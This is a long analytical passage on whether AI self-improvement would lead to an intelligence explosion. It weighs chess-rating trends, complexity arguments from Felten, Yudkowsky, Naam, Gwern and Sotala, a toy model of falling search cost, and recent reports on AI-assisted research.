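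Felten considered Elo the natural scale because chess officials had adopted it long before this dispute and the US Chess Federation spaces its skill classes evenly, 200 points apart. One reader answered that game results only rank players, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten accepted that this was arguably true of chess but said that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images a program labels wrongly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds it unclear whether "linear" or "exponential" describes chess progress better.

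Changing the scale would not by itself produce an explosion in Felten's model. If ExpElo grew by 33% a year while computing power grew by 60%, playing strength rose as computing power with an exponent of 0.61. Replacing log I with I^0.61 makes I grow roughly as T^2.6. If algorithms contributed another 60% a year, the exponent falls to 0.31 and I grows roughly as T^1.4. Both are faster than T log T but slower than any exponential.

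Other readers thought the straight line no longer held after AlphaZero. Felten estimated AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500, compared with 3,400 for Stockfish, a lead equal to two years of progress at the historical rate. He also expected growth on either scale to level off within a few years, because the best programs were approaching perfect play. A program that can often draw against a perfect player cannot be rated far below it, and Felten used Regan's research to estimate the perfect player's rating at around 3,600.

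Chess engines kept improving after they were predicted to level off. Stockfish's measured gains since version 11 add up to about 250 points even with some versions left out, enough to take a program from 3,400 past the supposed ceiling. The sum is only a rough check, since the gains come from different tests and a rating depends on the opponents and openings used. Chess must have some ceiling, but it comes from the rules of the game and is weak evidence of how much AI can improve.

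### Does every gain need a doubling?

Some sceptics think chess follows a general rule that each doubling of resources adds roughly the same amount of capability. Doubling a home computer's memory felt like about as big an improvement in the 1980s, when it meant adding half a megabyte, as it did 20 years later, when it meant adding 2,000 megabytes. A programmer can do noticeably more in two days than in one, but not noticeably more in 366 days than in 365. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold, while performance in Go, protein folding and weather prediction improved roughly linearly.

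Human evolution looks like an exception, because our ancestors' brains only tripled in size over five or six million years while their abilities changed enormously. The sceptics argue that apes already had excellent perception, movement and social reasoning, and that symbolic thought filled the one large gap. They doubt that AI could make a similar leap, because researchers are already working on every promising ability at once.

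With a better algorithm, the work needed to solve a problem may no longer grow exponentially with the problem's size. When cryptographers published the RSA-129 challenge, which was to find the prime factors of a 129-digit number, estimates put the computing time at around 10^15 years. Researchers factored the number within two decades, mainly because new algorithms made the work grow much more slowly with the number's length.

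Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the sceptical position as an "intelligence fizzle". An AI invests work w in improving itself and gets back log(w). If it reinvests that gain, the total return becomes log(w + log(w)), and so on. For w = 1,000,000, the first return is 13.8, and reinvesting it adds about 0.00001. As in Felten's equation, this assumes the gain adds to the AI's capacity for work instead of multiplying it.

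Yudkowsky then lists evidence that does not fit a single curve. Deep Rybka 3, a chess program running on an ordinary desktop processor, was rated about 3,200. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700, although its listed arithmetic speed was five times as high. The human cortex is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Intel's spending on processor development grew exponentially, but its processors improved even faster. On the other hand, the number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

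These observations can all be true because they describe returns on different investments. Yudkowsky therefore proposes modelling the returns on each investment separately. For example, a model of chess would give playing strength as a function of computing power and the time engineers spend improving the program. Each side in the debate would then have to state which growth curves it believes in and which historical facts would rule them out. Yudkowsky expects an explosion because he thinks history contradicts most of the regular curves that would prevent one, but he presents the full model as future work.

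### Does self-improvement converge?

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer, argued in two guest posts for the writer Charlie Stross that an intelligence explosion would die out even if the difficulty of designing a mind grew much more slowly than exponentially. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, praised both posts but disagreed, comparing the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations from a series of poorly known probabilities.

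Naam's main example was computational chemistry, which is still difficult even though a dollar buys trillions of times as much computing power as in the 1950s. The fastest methods, which are also the least accurate, take work proportional to the square of the problem's size. Naam wrote that, by analogy, an AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could do better by copying itself.

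The figure appears to come from dividing by the square root of 2 instead of multiplying by it. Suppose designers with intelligence 1 can build an AI with intelligence 2, and the work required grows as the square of the intelligence. The AI can do twice as much work as its designers in the same time, so its successor has an intelligence of 2 × √2, or 2.83. The next generations reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the sequence approaches 4. If the work instead grows exponentially with intelligence I, as e^I, the limit is about 3.15. In the calculations in Naam's second post, almost any difficulty that grew faster than linearly also led to convergence.

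The limit exists because each generation starts from nothing and has the same amount of time and computing power. If each AI can continue from its predecessor's work, the total work done, I², grows at a rate proportional to intelligence, I. Intelligence then rises at a constant rate without limit, which is still not an explosion. Gwern mainly objects to the assumption of fixed resources, since a capable AI could obtain more hardware.

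### Would the best agent solve only slightly larger problems?

Gwern reconstructs the general argument from complexity in eight steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to difficult complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger problems than other agents.
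4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, so do all AIs together.
8. AI will therefore make little difference in the long run.

The third step depends on what makes one agent better than another. An agent with a million times the computing power of another searches only 7.8 plies deeper if both have a base of 5.92. With equal computing power, however, an agent with a lower base can search several times as deep. Exponential cost therefore supports the third step only if greater intelligence does not lower the base.

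Gwern disputes this step mainly by pointing to faster hardware, better-written programs and larger budgets, which complexity classes ignore. That reply works well for problems whose cost grows as N², where a million times the computing power is enough to solve a problem 1,000 times as large, but it is much weaker for exponential problems.

Gwern's objections to the first step are stronger because they describe ways to avoid exponential search. An agent can accept approximate answers, use methods that work well on typical cases, or change the problem. Although the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. For 1,904,711 cities, they found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. A warehouse owner can change the problem by painting lines on the floor for a robot to follow, instead of building one that sees as well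 as a person.

The fourth and fifth steps fail in competitive settings, where small advantages can accumulate and decide the outcome. Gwern calculates that the 2016 program Komodo would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Gwern also notes that returns per neuron seem to diminish across the animal kingdom. Humans have 113 times as many neurons as cats and are not obviously 113 times as intelligent, but they have transformed the planet.

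The seventh step does not account for how cheaply people can copy software. When a reader said that near-perfect chess programs could multiply without limit, Felten replied that nobody wanted that many and that they would change little about human life. That reply would not apply to copies of a good AI researcher, which would have plenty of useful work to do.

Gwern's points about competition and copying show that AI could have enormous effects even with diminishing returns, but not that each generation of AI would improve faster than the last.

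### Can expertise replace search?

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, considers a version of the objection based on prediction. The world is unpredictable, so looking further ahead may require examining exponentially more possibilities and taking exponentially more measurements. Sotala answers that experts do not work through every possibility. They have learned which features matter and often recognise a good action immediately, much as a policy network directs a search towards a few promising moves.

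One of Sotala's examples is a fire officer whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The officer noticed that the room was too hot and too quiet for a small fire and, without first working out why, ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement the officer did not know about.

Sotala also cites the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition. Its best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so Sotala thinks it unlikely that they considered vastly more factors.

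A lower base would allow looking three times as far ahead, but a fixed gain of 200 days would fit this one comparison equally well. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing the groups at several levels of accuracy. Even then, a forecasting horizon is not the same as search depth, because forecasts also fail when information is missing.

Experts can develop this kind of judgement only when their field is regular enough and they find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get quick, clear feedback, while intelligence analysts may never learn whether they were right. In AI research, a program can quickly measure whether a change makes training faster, but it may take months to learn whether an idea works in a full-sized model. Learned judgement may therefore reduce the search more in some parts of AI research than in others.

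### A model with a falling base

A simple model shows how much the answer depends on whether each generation of AI lowers the base, B. The model starts with a budget of a billion positions and a base of 5.92. In the first version, each generation gets ten times the budget of the last. In the second, the budget stays the same and each generation reduces log(B) by 10%. The third combines both changes.

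| Generation | Depth with ten times the budget each time | Depth with log(B) cut by 10% each time | Depth with both | Base after the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 5.92 |
| 5 | 18.1 | 19.7 | 30.7 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 24.6 | 33.4 | 70.6 | 1.86 |
| 20 | 37.6 | 95.9 | 309 | 1.24 |

Each generation, a larger budget adds 1.3 plies to the search depth, while a lower base multiplies the depth by 1.11. The first two versions reach similar depths at the fifth generation, but by the twentieth the second searches much deeper, even though the budget in the first has grown by a factor of 10^20.

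The base can't be cut forever if it has a lower limit. Exact search on a uniform tree has already reached its limit of 5.92, so only programs that risk errors can go lower. The next table shows how the result depends on the limit.

| Lowest possible base | Cuts needed to reach it | Depth with a billion positions | Plies from each further tenfold budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.92 | 0 | 11.7 | 1.3 |
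| 2 | 9 | 29.9 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 51 | 5.7 |
| 1.1 | 28 | 217 | 24 |
| 1.01 | 50 | 2,083 | 231 |

Once the base reaches its floor, only a larger budget can add depth, and the sceptics' diminishing returns apply again. By then, the depth has grown less than threefold if the floor is 2, but almost 180-fold if it is 1.01.

The speed of the process depends on how hard each cut is to find. Suppose research speed is proportional to search depth, so each cut makes the next generation's research 1.11 times as fast. The table below gives the total time to reach two possible floors, in multiples of the time taken by the first cut.

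| Work for each cut, relative to the one before | Time to reach a base of 2 | Time to reach a base of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 | 9 |
| 1.11 times as much | 9 | 28 |
| 1.5 times as much | 40 | 13,000 |
| Twice as much | 247 | 18 million |

If the first cut takes a month and later ones are no harder, the base falls to 1.1 in about nine months. If each cut takes twice the work of the one before, reaching even a base of 2 takes more than 20 years. An explosion therefore requires both a low floor on the base and improvements that do not get much harder to find.

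Progress could also slow because each round of improvement takes some minimum time. If the base had no floor and every cut were equally hard, each generation in the model would be 10% shorter than the last, and infinitely many would fit into ten times the length of the first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that such growth is unlikely because no research cycle can shrink to nothing. Changing the software around an AI model may take seconds, but developing a better method of pretraining takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. If generations stop getting shorter, a steady percentage gain in each one gives ordinary exponential growth, though possibly at a very high rate.

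Chess gives some idea of how fast a base can fall. Each round of search multiplied the number of positions by about 4.1 for Crafty in the mid-1990s and 1.24 for Stockfish 17 in 2024, which implies that log(B) fell by roughly 6% a year. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different test positions and the depths are nominal. But ratings rose roughly in a straight line over that period, so a falling base is compatible with the pattern Felten relied on.

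The model calculates how deeply a program can search, but not how much that depth improves an AI's ability to design its successor, which an intelligence explosion depends on. If each extra ply adds less to that ability than the one before, research might not speed up in proportion to depth, even while the base of the exponential keeps falling.

### Evidence from AI research

Evidence from AI research is more relevant than chess, but it is mixed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. But Kaplan also described computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

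Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. This counts against the view that only exponentially larger computers can produce better AI, but it does not show whether the new algorithms lower the base of a search, the factor by which its cost grows with each extra ply. If the gain is equivalent to six times the budget, it adds about one ply a year at base 5.92. If the saving is larger on harder problems, the base may be falling. An average efficiency gain cannot distinguish these cases. The estimate also concerns the computation used to train models, not the computation those models would need to design better ones.

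OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures research work more directly. Of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. If every task took a person three hours and the agents failed at a constant rate, the task length at which they succeeded half the time would have risen from about 1.4 hours to 2.7.

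Task length, however, is a poor measure of search depth. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models, so success depends heavily on the type of work. The models, their tools and the computation per task may also have changed between March and October. A higher success rate could come from a larger search, a lower base or better knowledge of OpenAI's systems.

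Even a large increase in completed tasks may not speed up overall research. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

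The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a lot while the remaining human work limits the pace, or it might speed up research just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In the model above, that balance occurs when each cut takes 1.11 times as much work as the last.

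A steady rise in an index, like a steady rise in Elo, may look exponential on another scale. Other measures, including OpenAI's pretraining loss, are moving faster, but they do not measure how well AI designs AI.

None of these sources reports how the computation needed for a research problem grows with the problem's size. Measuring that would require testing successive AI systems on graded research problems, as was done for theorem provers, and recording how much work each improvement took to find. Even then, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that returns measured over a limited range cannot establish whether growth will explode, because the outcome depends on what happens beyond that range.
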